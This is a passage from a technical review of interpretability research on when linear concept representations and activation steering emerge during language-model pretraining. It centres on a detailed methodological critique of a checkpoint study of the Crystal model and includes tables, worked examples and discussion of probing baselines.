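Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on English sentences about one kind of fact at a time, again pairing true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. Memorisation again came before separation. They did not test whether a truth direction learned from one kind of fact worked for another.

To test control, the researchers used Llama-3-8B, a fully trained model from Meta. When a statement about which language someone speaks followed two false sentences, the correct answer was about four and a half times less likely than when it followed two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. The researchers then added three times the difference of means to the activations in layer 11, and the correct answer generally became more likely,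 even after false sentences. So a truth direction that can be read from a model's activations can also steer the model. But this test covers only one kind of fact in a fully trained model, so it doesn't show whether linear separability and steerability emerged together during training.

They also measured checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI. Each input contained several factual statements. Those before the last were either all true or all false, and the probe classified them as one or the other. The entropy gap in the table is how much more spread out the model's probabilities for the final answer were after false statements than after true ones.

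| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 110,000 | 84.9% | 0.485 | 0.835 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The clear order seen in the small network is mostly absent in Pythia. Separation rises while the model is still learning facts, which the researchers attribute to the steady supply of new facts in real text. By step 3,000, the entropy gap had reached over 40% of its final size, but the probe was only a little better than chance. False context was apparently affecting the output before a linear probe could detect it well, although the probe's below-chance score at step 0 suggests that its measurements are noisy. The separation builds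 up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that normalization creates it in Pythia. They present their mechanism as one possible way for a linear representation of truth to form, and they did not steer any of the Pythia checkpoints.

### Counting facts in the training text

The truth experiment shows when one concept becomes linear. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) investigates why some concepts become linear and others don't. It compares 24 factual relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, in three open models: OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B from the Allen Institute for AI, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

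Linearity here is a property of a whole relation. If $s$ is the activation for a subject such as "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet", the relation is linear if a single matrix $W$ and offset $b$ give

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

for every musician and instrument. The researchers estimated $W$ from eight examples by measuring how small changes in $s$ change $o$. A shared offset of the king-and-queen kind is the special case in which $W$ leaves $s$ unchanged.

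They scored each relation in two ways. Faithfulness measures readability, as the share of cases in which the linear map predicts the same token as the model. Causality measures control. The experimenters invert the map to find the change in $s$ that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", make that change, and check whether the model's answer changes to "guitar". They relied mainly on causality, because a model that keeps predicting the same token, as early checkpoints tend to do, can score high on faithfulness. Causality still differs considerably from steerability, because each edit is computed for one pair of answers, whereas a steering vector is a fixed direction that has to work for every input.

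To measure frequency, Merullo and colleagues searched the roughly 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for more than 10,000 names and counted how often a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. This gave them exact counts up to any checkpoint. For GPT-J they had to count over whole documents instead, which gave almost the same results when they tried it on OLMo.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times subject-object pairs co-occurred, 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with object frequency. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Larger models may need less exposure, but three models with different training data are too few to tell. The thresholds are not strict, since some relations became linear with fewer co-occurrences.

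The eight OLMo checkpoints run from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens were usually linear by then, so exposure seems to matter more than the stage of training. Relations would therefore become linear at different points in training. If the pairs in one relation co-occur 1,000 times in every 40 billion tokens, that relation reaches OLMo-7B's threshold almost immediately. A relation twenty times rarer would reach it at 800 billion tokens.

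Frequency could also work through something else, such as how well the model knows the facts. In OLMo-7B, accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt correlated with frequency at 0.74, nearly as strongly as causality did. Accuracy and causality sometimes differed widely. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for that relation was only 44%, and those stars and constellations had co-occurred just 21 times on average. For the relation between foods and countries, causality was 65% at one point in training, when accuracy was only 42%. But such cases were rare, and by the end of training the two scores differed by 11 percentage points on average.

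For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation with frequency fell to 0.42. Merullo and colleagues suspect that counting pairs of words works less well here, because a text can convey that a historian researches history without using both words.

Co-occurrence frequency may not be the best predictor for every measure of linearity. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports that in OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.57 with object frequency and 0.46 with co-occurrence. This study measured readability rather than control and used rank correlations, so its results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

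Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would mean retraining models on altered data. *Rewriting History* (2025) does this with less compute by retraining OLMo 2 from an early checkpoint for 150 steps on edited documents. The edits included changes to how often terms co-occurred, and the outcomes measured were whether the model learned facts and whether it showed gender bias in interpreting pronouns. Fitting linear maps before and after such edits would test the frequency explanation directly.

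### Changing the data and then steering

For toxicity, researchers have changed the pretraining data and then tested both readability and control. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) begins with a toy transformer that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions, so some feature directions had to overlap. When one group of features was rare in the training data, their directions overlapped more with those of other features, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of the rare group. Steering along an overlapping direction also affects unrelated features, so rare concepts should be harder to steer cleanly.

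They then trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total. To test readability, they fitted a probe to each attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The probes' average accuracy at recognising toxic text was only about one percentage point higher in the 25% model than in the model trained without 4chan text. The 25% model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate.

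To test control, they steered 30 of the heads away from toxicity and had an automated tool rate the output from 0 to 100. They also measured the error in predicting ordinary web text, to see how much damage the steering did.

| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Prediction error, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
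| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Weak steering reduced toxicity by 5 points in the model trained without 4chan data and by 33 points in the model trained on 10% 4chan data, and it damaged prediction almost equally in both. Because the experimenters chose the training data, this is good evidence that exposure to a concept in pretraining can make it easier to steer.

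It is weaker evidence that separability is the reason. The probes compared models trained with 0% and 25% 4chan data, but toxicity after steering was lowest at 10%. It rose again above 10%, though it stayed below that of the model without 4chan data. If separability kept improving up to 25%, the model with the best separability was not the least toxic after steering. But unsteered toxicity was also rising over most of this range, so higher toxicity after steering doesn't necessarily mean that steering had a weaker effect. Running probes and measuring steering slopes at every percentage would settle this.

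Training on 4chan data also made methods that add no vector more effective. Asking for respectful output reduced toxicity by 9 points in the model trained without 4chan data and by 20 points in the model trained with 10%. Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers lowered the toxicity score to 38.9 in the first model and 27.5 in the second. Perhaps a model with more exposure to toxic text learns the concept more fully, which makes toxicity easier both to detect in the model and to change by several methods.

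The result may not carry over to every concept. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats durably kept that knowledge out of models. It speculates that "bad data" helps only with tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge.

### Could frequency explain why anger comes before sadness?

In She and colleagues' experiments, anger became steerable earlier in pretraining than sadness. This could be because angry text is more common, so the model would have seen enough of it sooner, but neither She and colleagues nor any of the experiments above tested this explanation. The toxicity experiment is the closer precedent because anger, like toxicity, is a tendency rather than a precise fact.

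Counting the text that expresses each emotion would require a classifier rather than a word search, because a sad passage may never use the word "sad" and an article about anger management may not be angry. There is also little reason to assume that frequency alone determines how steerable a concept is. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) studied a model that sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and steered nine concepts by changing which subnetworks the model used. Religion responded most strongly, even though its words were already more probable than those of most other concepts. This is evidence against the idea that rare concepts steer best, but it doesn't establish that common ones do.

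If steerability depended only on a fixed amount of exposure to a concept, and anger became steerable after half as much training as sadness, then angry text should be about twice as common as sad text. A better test would be to train two small models on the same text, except with much of the angry material removed for one and much of the sad material removed for the other, and to steer both at every checkpoint. If frequency explains the order, sadness should become steerable first in the model trained on little angry text.

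## The main checkpoint study: steering a model at successive stages of pretraining

Frequency would have to explain why anger became steerable before sadness, but that order comes from a single training run. She and colleagues took checkpoints of Crystal, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and tried to steer each one toward six emotions and toward correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) had released these checkpoints in *LLM360*, along with the model, its training data and its code. The model has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

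### From prompts to ratings

The checkpoints were 15,000 training steps apart. The raw checkpoints could not hold a conversation. For example, when the researchers typed an insult, one checkpoint produced a notice about a band's new album. The researchers therefore fine-tuned every checkpoint briefly on dialogue before testing it.

The researchers used pairs of prompts to find a direction for an emotion. ChatGPT-4 wrote 1,500 short scenarios, such as getting an unexpected compliment from a friend. Each prompt names an emotion, describes a scenario that fits it, and ends with a request for the intensity of that emotion. One prompt in each pair has the target emotion, such as happiness, and the other has a different one, such as sadness or anger. The researchers drew 256 random pairs for each experiment, then used some to find the direction and the rest to test it.

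Their method, the Intervention Detector, treats each layer separately. For each pair, it subtracts the activation at the last token of the second prompt from the activation at the last token of the first. It then normalises these differences, so that all coordinates have a similar scale, and applies PCA. The first principal component, $v$, serves as the concept direction. The Intervention Detector score of a test prompt with activation $h$ is the inner product

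$$I = h\cdot v.$$

To steer, the researchers added $40v$ to the activation in each of the top ten layers, using that layer's own $v$.

ChatGPT rated how strongly each reply expressed the emotion, relative to a reference reply defined as a 10. The reference was a steered reply from CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned chat model built on the final checkpoint. Each emotion had its own reference, so a 5 for sadness and a 5 for anger may differ in intensity.

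For the multiple-choice questions, the paired prompts contained a correct and an incorrect answer. Here the researchers could measure success by accuracy, counting the answer letter with the highest logit as the model's choice.

### What changed during training

Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of training, when its effect began to rise sharply. The model could express anger when prompted well before that, so She et al. conclude that expressing an emotion and being steerable toward it are separate abilities. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which responded more weakly and still gave inconclusive results at the end of training.

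The scores changed over roughly the same period. Before 48% of training was complete, the scores for anger looked like noise in every layer. After 68%, they exceeded 0.8 in the upper layers, and high scores then spread to more layers. The other emotions showed similar patterns. The researchers repeated the measurement with five random seeds.

They also looked for other signs that the activations were becoming more structured. Early in training, the first principal component explained about as much variance as each of the next few, but by the end it explained far more. In layer 28, the cosine similarity between concept directions from different checkpoints dropped suddenly around when steering began to work, and it dropped earlier for emotions that became steerable earlier. The emotions that became steerable earlier also formed more distinct clusters in a t-SNE plot, a nonlinear map of the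 activations onto two dimensions, though the researchers acknowledge that this does not show linear separability.

On the multiple-choice questions, steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones. RACE tests reading comprehension, OBQA tests factual knowledge, and the two ARC sets contain school science questions. The researchers compared the change from lower to higher accuracy with the largest jump in score between adjacent layers. They computed $I_l - I_{l-1}$ for every layer $l$ at each checkpoint and looked for the checkpoint with the largest value.

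| Question set | Largest jump in score | Steering becomes effective |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 93% of training | 90% |
| OBQA | 63% | 65% |
| ARC-Challenge | 99% | 99% |
| ARC-Easy | 100% | 98% |

These findings are the main direct evidence that concepts become steerable as they become separable. But the researchers report no classifier accuracy, AUROC or separation index for any checkpoint, and they give no coefficient for the correlation they call "strong". Their evidence for separability consists of the score and the measures derived from it.

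### Does the score measure separation?

The scores of angry prompts can rise without anger becoming easier to tell from other emotions. Suppose angry prompts average 0.5 and other prompts average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The separation index $d'$ is then 1. If every activation doubles in length, the averages become 1.0 and 0.6 and the standard deviation becomes 0.4, so $d'$ is still 1. If all activations instead move by the same amount along $v$, so that every score rises by 0.3, angry prompts average 0.8 and $d'$ is again 1.

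The score can therefore rise whether separation rises, stays constant or falls. Ruling out the last two would require knowing how the activations' length and average position changed during training, which She and colleagues do not report.

The plotted values may not be raw inner products anyway. An activation with 4,096 coordinates can have an inner product of almost any size with $v$, so it would be a coincidence if all the values fell on a scale where 0.8 is high. The entropy measure points the same way. To see whether high scores were concentrated in a few layers, the researchers divided each layer's score by the sum over all layers and computed

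$$E = -\sum_l p_l\log p_l, \qquad p_l = \frac{I_l}{\sum_k I_k}.$$

The logarithm requires every $p_l$ to be positive, but an inner product can be negative. The researchers may have rescaled the scores first, or the average scores may have happened to be positive. Neither version of the paper explains how they scaled the heatmaps.

The meaning of 0.8 depends heavily on how they computed it. If they divided each inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, the result is a cosine, which does not grow with the activation's length. A cosine of 0.8 would mean that $v$ accounts for 64% of the activation's squared length. That is a lot for a single emotion, and would suggest that $v$ had picked up something common to all the prompts. If they divided each heatmap by its largest value, 0.8 means 80% of that value. Some cell would then reach 1 even for a concept the model does not represent, and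 values for different emotions would not be comparable. If they plotted the share of test pairs in which the prompt with the emotion scored higher, 0.8 would be direct evidence of separation, since guessing gives 0.5, but that isn't the formula they give.

The growing share of the first principal component does not show that a concept is becoming more linearly separable. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 2 units on average, and the differences between paired activations also vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 directions. If PCA does not subtract the average shift, the first component accounts for (4 + 1)/(4 + 100), or about 5%, of the total sum of squares. Yet the prompt with the concept scores higher along the concept direction in about 98% of pairs. If the variation in the other 99 directions shrinks, the first component's share rises, but the separation along the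 concept direction stays the same.

### PCA can remove the concept it should find

PCA normally begins by centring the data, which means subtracting the average row from every row. Here each row is the difference between a prompt with the concept and one without it, so the average row is the difference of means. Centring therefore removes the concept's average effect, which the method should extract.

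Four pairs might have the differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The concept moves every activation by 2 along the first axis, and the second axis contains unrelated variation. Without centring, the squared values add up to 16 on the first axis and 4 on the second, so the first component lies along the first axis, which is the concept's direction. Centring subtracts the average difference, (2, 0), and leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first component then lies along the second axis, at a right angle to the concept.

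Shuffling the signs avoids the problem. If the experimenter reverses the subtraction in the last two pairs, the four differences become (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, −1) and (−2, 1). Their average is zero, so centring changes nothing and PCA finds the first axis again.

The formulas in She and colleagues' published version always subtract the prompt without the concept from the prompt with it. The researchers do not mention shuffling or say whether their PCA centres the data. Their normalisation step could also remove the mean, because normalisation commonly subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

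With these prompts, centring could badly distort the direction for "happiness". The prompts without happiness describe sadness, anger or fear, so the differences vary with the emotion. Once centring removes the average difference, the largest remaining variation might be between sad and angry prompts, and the "happiness" direction could end up describing that contrast.

There is good evidence that this did not happen in the finished model. Adding the happiness direction to CrystalChat produced gushing replies, and adding the sadness direction produced sad ones. The researchers also report that difference-of-means vectors, which do not have this problem, can give similar heatmaps. Even centred PCA can find a concept if the concept's strength varies enough from pair to pair. For example, centring the differences (1, 0) and (3, 0) gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which still lie along the concept's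 axis.

At earlier checkpoints, however, PCA may have picked a different direction. Suppose some other feature of the prompts varied most until 60% of training, and anger varied most from then on. The extracted vector would change abruptly, its cosine similarity with earlier vectors would drop, and steering would begin to work. She and colleagues observed all three of these changes. In this scenario, a difference-of-means vector might have steered the model much earlier, and 68% would be when PCA found the direction rather than when the model acquired it.

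The drop in similarity is also hard to square with the idea that the early vectors were just noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. If the similarity fell sharply, the earlier vectors must have had something in common. (Another possible reason for a drop is that PCA does not determine the sign of its components. If $v$ turned into $-v$ between two checkpoints, the cosine would fall from near 1 to near −1 although the axis had not moved. The vector would also steer the wrong way unless the researchers corrected the sign, a step they do not describe.)

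Steering the same checkpoints with difference-of-means vectors would show how much of the timing depends on PCA. The researchers leave that comparison to future work.

### One steering strength for every checkpoint

She and colleagues say they used a multiplier of 40 in the top ten layers for all experiments. But in their list of limitations, they say effects were most pronounced at a multiplier of about 10 for the Crystal models and 3 for Amber, a second model. They do not explain the difference. If both statements are right, the main experiments used about four times the most effective multiplier for Crystal.

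Tan and colleagues measure steerability as a slope, which cannot be calculated from a single steering strength. Testing one strength shows only whether steering worked at that strength. It could fail because the strength was too low, or because it was so high that the reply became incoherent. In CrystalChat, for example, a multiplier of 60 in the last fifteen layers turned the happy replies into repeated exclamations about sharing and sunshine.

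The same multiplier can also give a different relative push at different checkpoints. If $v$ has length 1, adding $40v$ to an activation of length 100 is a push of 40% of the activation's length. If the activation grows to 200, the push is only 20%. The next layer normalises the activation before using it, so the relative size of the push matters more than its absolute size. Growing activations would therefore raise the raw score but weaken steering, so growth alone cannot explain why both increased. Shrinking activations would have the opposite effects. The pushes also add up across layers, because the residual stream carries each one forward. If the layers' directions agree, ten additions of $40v$ could amount to as much as $400v$ by the last layer.

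The order of the emotions may also depend on how strongly the model is steered. In the published sample replies from CrystalChat to the same insult, the anger vector with a multiplier of 40 produced a rebuke when added to the last five layers and a stream of abuse when added to the last seven. The happiness and sadness vectors had no recognisable effect in seven layers but a clear one in eleven.

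The main experiments used ten layers, which is well above what anger needs but, for sadness, lies between a setting that failed and one that worked. If the earlier checkpoints behaved similarly, steering toward sadness would seem to start working late and stay weak simply because sadness needs stronger steering. The evidence can't establish this explanation because it consists of single replies to one insult, which is more likely to prompt anger than happiness. Varying the multiplier at every checkpoint and using several neutral prompts would test it.

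### Fine-tuning before the test

The brief fine-tuning was sensible, because a reply that ignores the conversation can't be rated for anger. But the experiment therefore measured how steerable each checkpoint was after fine-tuning. A later checkpoint could have the same concept directions as an earlier one but learn dialogue more quickly from a small number of examples. Steering would then seem to emerge because the later checkpoint was better at dialogue after fine-tuning.

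It is also unclear how much fine-tuning each checkpoint received. According to the text, the researchers made one pass over a tenth of a dialogue collection, which would be about 46 million of its 458 million tokens. But their listed settings are 260 iterations with four sequences of at most 512 tokens, which comes to at most about half a million tokens, smaller by a factor of more than 80.

The researchers measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge before and after fine-tuning to check that it had not changed the models too much. Accuracy rose by 0 to 2.7 percentage points. This shows that the models' general ability changed little, but fine-tuning could still have strengthened concept directions without affecting accuracy on science questions. Computing $d'$ on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning would show whether those directions were already there.

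### The comparison across four question sets

Across the four question sets, the percentages for jumps in score and effective steering have a correlation of 0.996 and never differ by more than three points.

But the checkpoints are about seven percentage points apart, so differences of one to three points mean little. Some of the percentages, such as 98% and 99%, don't match any checkpoint in the researchers' list, where the last two are at 95.16% and 100%. The researchers may have interpolated these values. Both ARC sets then show that steering helps only at the final checkpoint, which is also how the text describes them.

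OBQA ranks first on both measures, RACE second, and the two ARC sets last. If the two rankings were unrelated, there would be a one in twelve chance that OBQA and RACE took the same places in both. This suggests that the measures are related, but four question sets are too few to be strong evidence.

The jump in score also depends on the scale of the activations. If all activations double in length, so does every difference between neighbouring layers. A model whose activations grew steadily during training would therefore tend to have its largest jump near the end, which is also when steering became effective for three of the four sets. This shared trend cannot explain OBQA, whose largest jump came at 63%, so OBQA is the most informative row in the table. The largest jump also has limited use as a signal during training, because a later checkpoint might exceed it and it can't be identified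 until training is over.

The prompts for these questions have a more basic problem. Those with a correct answer end by asking for the probability that the statement is true, factual or correct. Those with an incorrect answer end by asking for the probability that it is false, wrong or incorrect. The last few words alone are enough to tell the two kinds apart. A direction taken from the final token could represent the difference between "true" and "false" in the question, regardless of whether the model knows the answer. (The emotion prompts have a similar flaw, since they name the emotion just before the final token.)

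She and colleagues concede that the direction may not correspond to truthfulness or correctness, but point out that it still improves accuracy. The improvement is evidence that the direction does something useful, but it does not show that correct and incorrect answers had become separable, because the prompts would be separable by their wording anyway.

A large vector in any direction can disrupt a model, and early checkpoints may be easier to disrupt than later ones, so their lower accuracy also doesn't show that the concept was inseparable. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the early drop in accuracy was specific to the concept.

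### Crystal's data and learning rate changed too

Crystal's developers changed its training data partway through. *Crystal* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two main phases and a short third phase for adapting the model to popular programming languages. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, fell steeply during the second phase.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Adaptation |
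|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 345 billion | 927 billion | 100 billion |
| Data | 95% language, 5% code | 37% language, 63% code | Mostly Python and web code |
| Steps | 79,721 | 214,387 | 27,590 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.012 | 0.0088 | 0.002 |
| Lowest learning rate | 0.0087 | 0.00014 | 0.0002 |

The percentages in She and colleagues' list of checkpoints seem to refer to Phase 2 alone. The list begins with 7.00%, 13.99% and 20.99%, and an interval of 15,000 steps is 7.00% of Phase 2 but only 5.1% of the first two phases together. If so, the study contains no checkpoint from Phase 1. If the 68% for anger is on the same scale, anger became steerable after about 975 billion tokens, or 77% of the way through the first two phases.

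When Phase 2 began, the sudden increase in code made the model worse at many language tasks. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text, fell from about 71 to 67 within the first thousand steps. Tao and colleagues report that the model needed about 70% of Phase 2 to recover. Anger became steerable at almost exactly that point, so its "emergence" could be part of the recovery.

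Accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a similar setback, falling from 42.8% at the end of Phase 1 to 37.8% at She and colleagues' first checkpoint, 7% of the way through Phase 2. It did not return to its old level for good until the 78% checkpoint. It stayed between 41% and 43% from 28% to 70% of Phase 2 and then jumped by four points, the largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints. General ability therefore improved sharply at about the same time as steering toward anger, which weakens the claim that the two are separate.

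Perhaps Crystal was already steerable toward anger at the end of Phase 1, lost that steerability when the data changed, and then regained it. Or perhaps its language ability began to grow again, which improved its replies and so made anger easier to detect. Steering the last checkpoint of Phase 1 would show whether the steerability seen later was new or regained.

The falling learning rate is another possible explanation. When the rate is high, each batch of data changes the parameters a lot, which may make concept directions noisy. As the rate falls, the parameters settle. The values in the table suggest that the rate declined almost linearly through both phases. If so, the rate at 68% of Phase 2 was about a third of what it was at the start of that phase, and it was close to its minimum when steering began to help on ARC.

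She and colleagues considered such an effect and repeated their measurements with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower. But they varied the rate in the brief fine-tuning and did not change the pretraining schedule. A proper test would take one checkpoint from the middle of pretraining and continue training two copies on the same data, one with a constant learning rate and one with a falling rate. If only the second copy became steerable, the falling rate would be responsible.

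### What Amber adds

Amber is better than Crystal for ruling out an effect of the data phases, because Liu and colleagues shuffled all of its training text before dividing it into 360 chunks, which kept the mixture roughly constant. When She and colleagues computed scores for the six emotions at every tenth of Amber's training, they found a pattern similar to Crystal's. Scores can therefore also grow in a model that doesn't switch to code midway through training. The falling learning rate remains a possible cause, because Amber's rate also fell, from 0.0003 to 0.00003.

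For Amber, the researchers published only the score heatmaps. They must have steered it at some point, since they report that a multiplier of about 3 worked best, but they give no results by checkpoint. When they write that their observations hold across model families, this applies to the scores. Whether Amber becomes steerable when its scores rise is unknown. (They also tested refusal in Crystal, using prompts from an earlier steering study that differ only in the answer token, and again obtained similar heatmaps but did not report steering results.)

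She and her colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They say they tested only two models of similar size, tuned the multiplier by trial and error, and did not investigate why the best value differed between models. They add that emotions have no correct answers to check against, so ratings by ChatGPT are subjective and nobody can identify the exact moment when a concept becomes steerable. They call their measures heuristic cues that can indicate roughly when in training steering begins to work, provided the prompts are good and the model can follow basic instructions. The results fit this modest claim better than the much stronger claim that separability makes concepts steerable.

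They also say they did not use linear probes because probes require extra training, and they wanted a way to monitor a model with little compute. But fitting a logistic regression to a few hundred activations takes far less compute than fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model at every checkpoint. The separation index and the AUROC require no training, because both are calculated from the same test-prompt scores.

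## Probing through training: how much separability exists before learning

She and colleagues linked steerability to separability without fitting a probe at any checkpoint. A probe would have measured separability more directly, but a high score would still be weak evidence that training had created the concept. A probe can do well on an untrained network's activations, even for new prompts, because those activations already carry information about the words. We therefore need to know how much separability existed before training to judge how much training added.

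### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

In 1965 Thomas Cover, an information theorist, counted the ways of labelling a set of points that a hyperplane can separate. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and label each one positive or negative. There are $2^N$ ways to do this. If the points are in general position, meaning that no $d+1$ of them lie on one hyperplane, the number of separable labellings is

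$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

When $N$ is at most $d+1$, the sum equals $2^{N-1}$, so every labelling is separable. For example, She and colleagues' 256 pairs of prompts give 512 activations in 4,096 dimensions, which a hyperplane can always split, even if the labels are random and the network is untrained. A probe therefore has to be tested on examples it wasn't trained on.

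Using more examples makes separability by chance less likely, but only beyond a certain number. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, the share of labellings that are linearly separable equals the chance that $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin give at most $d$ heads. In 4,096 dimensions, this share is exactly half at 8,194 points. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a note from New York University, gives a bell-curve approximation for large sets, which puts the share at 98.5% for 8,000 points and 1.2% for 8,400.

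The difference of means doesn't search for a boundary, yet it overfits too. Suppose 512 activations are pure noise, with independent coordinates of equal variance, and we assign half of them at random to each class. Each activation contributes to its own class mean, which pulls the direction slightly towards it. With $n$ examples per class, the separation index on those same activations is about

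$$d' \approx \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times 4096}{256}} \approx 5.7,$$

an almost perfect separation of two groups that do not differ. On new activations, $d'$ would be close to zero. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect would be smaller, but this is still a reason to score a direction only on fresh prompts.

### What fresh prompts leave open

A probe's good score on prompts it wasn't trained on shows that the labels follow some pattern in the activations. The model may not have learned that pattern, because the prompts already contain patterns and an untrained network preserves many of them in its activations.

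Before training, every token has a random vector, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The attention layers weigh earlier tokens roughly equally, so the activation at the last token contains roughly an average of the vectors in the prompt. As a simplified case, suppose the activation has 4,096 dimensions and is the average of 20 token vectors of length 1, and that half the prompts contain the word "steal". Projecting onto the vector for "steal" gives a value about 1/20 = 0.05 higher for those prompts. The other tokens add noise with a standard deviation of 0.0034, so $d'$ is about 15. With 64 dimensions, $d'$ would be under 2.

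If "steal" is common in harmful prompts and rare in harmless ones, a probe can use the word to classify new prompts as well as the ones it was fitted on. But no steering vector will make an untrained network write about theft, because its later layers have not learned to write anything. This kind of separability is therefore not sufficient for steering. It might be necessary, but it already exists at step 0, so it cannot explain why steering begins to work at 68% of training.

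### Random labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from memorising words. Their probes used representations from ELMo, a language model released in 2018, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising the one assigned to each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

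A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags but also 92.8% on random ones, so its high accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The same problem can arise between checkpoints, because if training makes words easier or harder to identify, probe accuracy will change even if the representation of the concept does not.

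*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. The paper still agrees that probing needs controlled baselines, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard one. If the experimenter instead gives each example, rather than each word, its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new examples, so this control can reveal overfitting but not reliance on word identity.

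Concepts such as harmfulness belong to whole prompts, so a control task has no obvious single word to label at random. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adds that probe capacity, the main concern behind control tasks, matters less for a difference-of-means direction taken from one set of prompts and tested on another. It instead uses random labels and random directions as controls, and judges each result against the spread of its control. The two controls differed more in their spread than in their average, so a single random run would be a poor baseline.

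None of these controls replaces a baseline from an untrained network, which Hewitt and Liang regard as a complement to their own control. They cite Zhang and Bowman's earlier finding that trained and random networks are easier to tell apart when the probe has few training examples, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words.

Subtracting the untrained baseline from a trained model's score can misrepresent how much separability training added. For classes with normally distributed scores, an increase in AUROC from 0.9 to 0.999, only about 0.1, more than doubles the separation, from a $d'$ of 1.8 to 4.4. A probe's score can also stay flat during training while the information it uses changes, if cues from single words become weaker as a learned concept becomes stronger.

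### When readability comes before behaviour

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked selectivity over 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000. They probed for twelve properties, including part of speech, named entity type and word frequency. They warn that nobody has independently validated the usual assumption that changes in probe performance reflect what the model is learning.

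They therefore added a measure based on the model's prediction error. The gradient of this error with respect to an activation shows which small changes to the activation would affect the error most. Concept Energy measures how strongly these gradients concentrate in the directions that a probe uses:

$$\text{energy} = \log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{k/d} - \log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{k/d},$$

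where $\pi$ is the share of the squared gradients that falls within the probe's $k$ directions, and $k/d$ is the share expected for random directions. For example, the part-of-speech probe uses 15 of Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, or 1.5%. If those directions received 6% of the squared gradients and the control probe's directions received 3%, the energy would be 1.

The first peak in energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for eleven of the twelve properties in Pythia-410M and nine in Pythia-1B. That order depends on using the first peak. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point when half of the total positive energy had accumulated, that point came first for only four properties in each model. They also stress that energy does not show whether a model relies on a concept.

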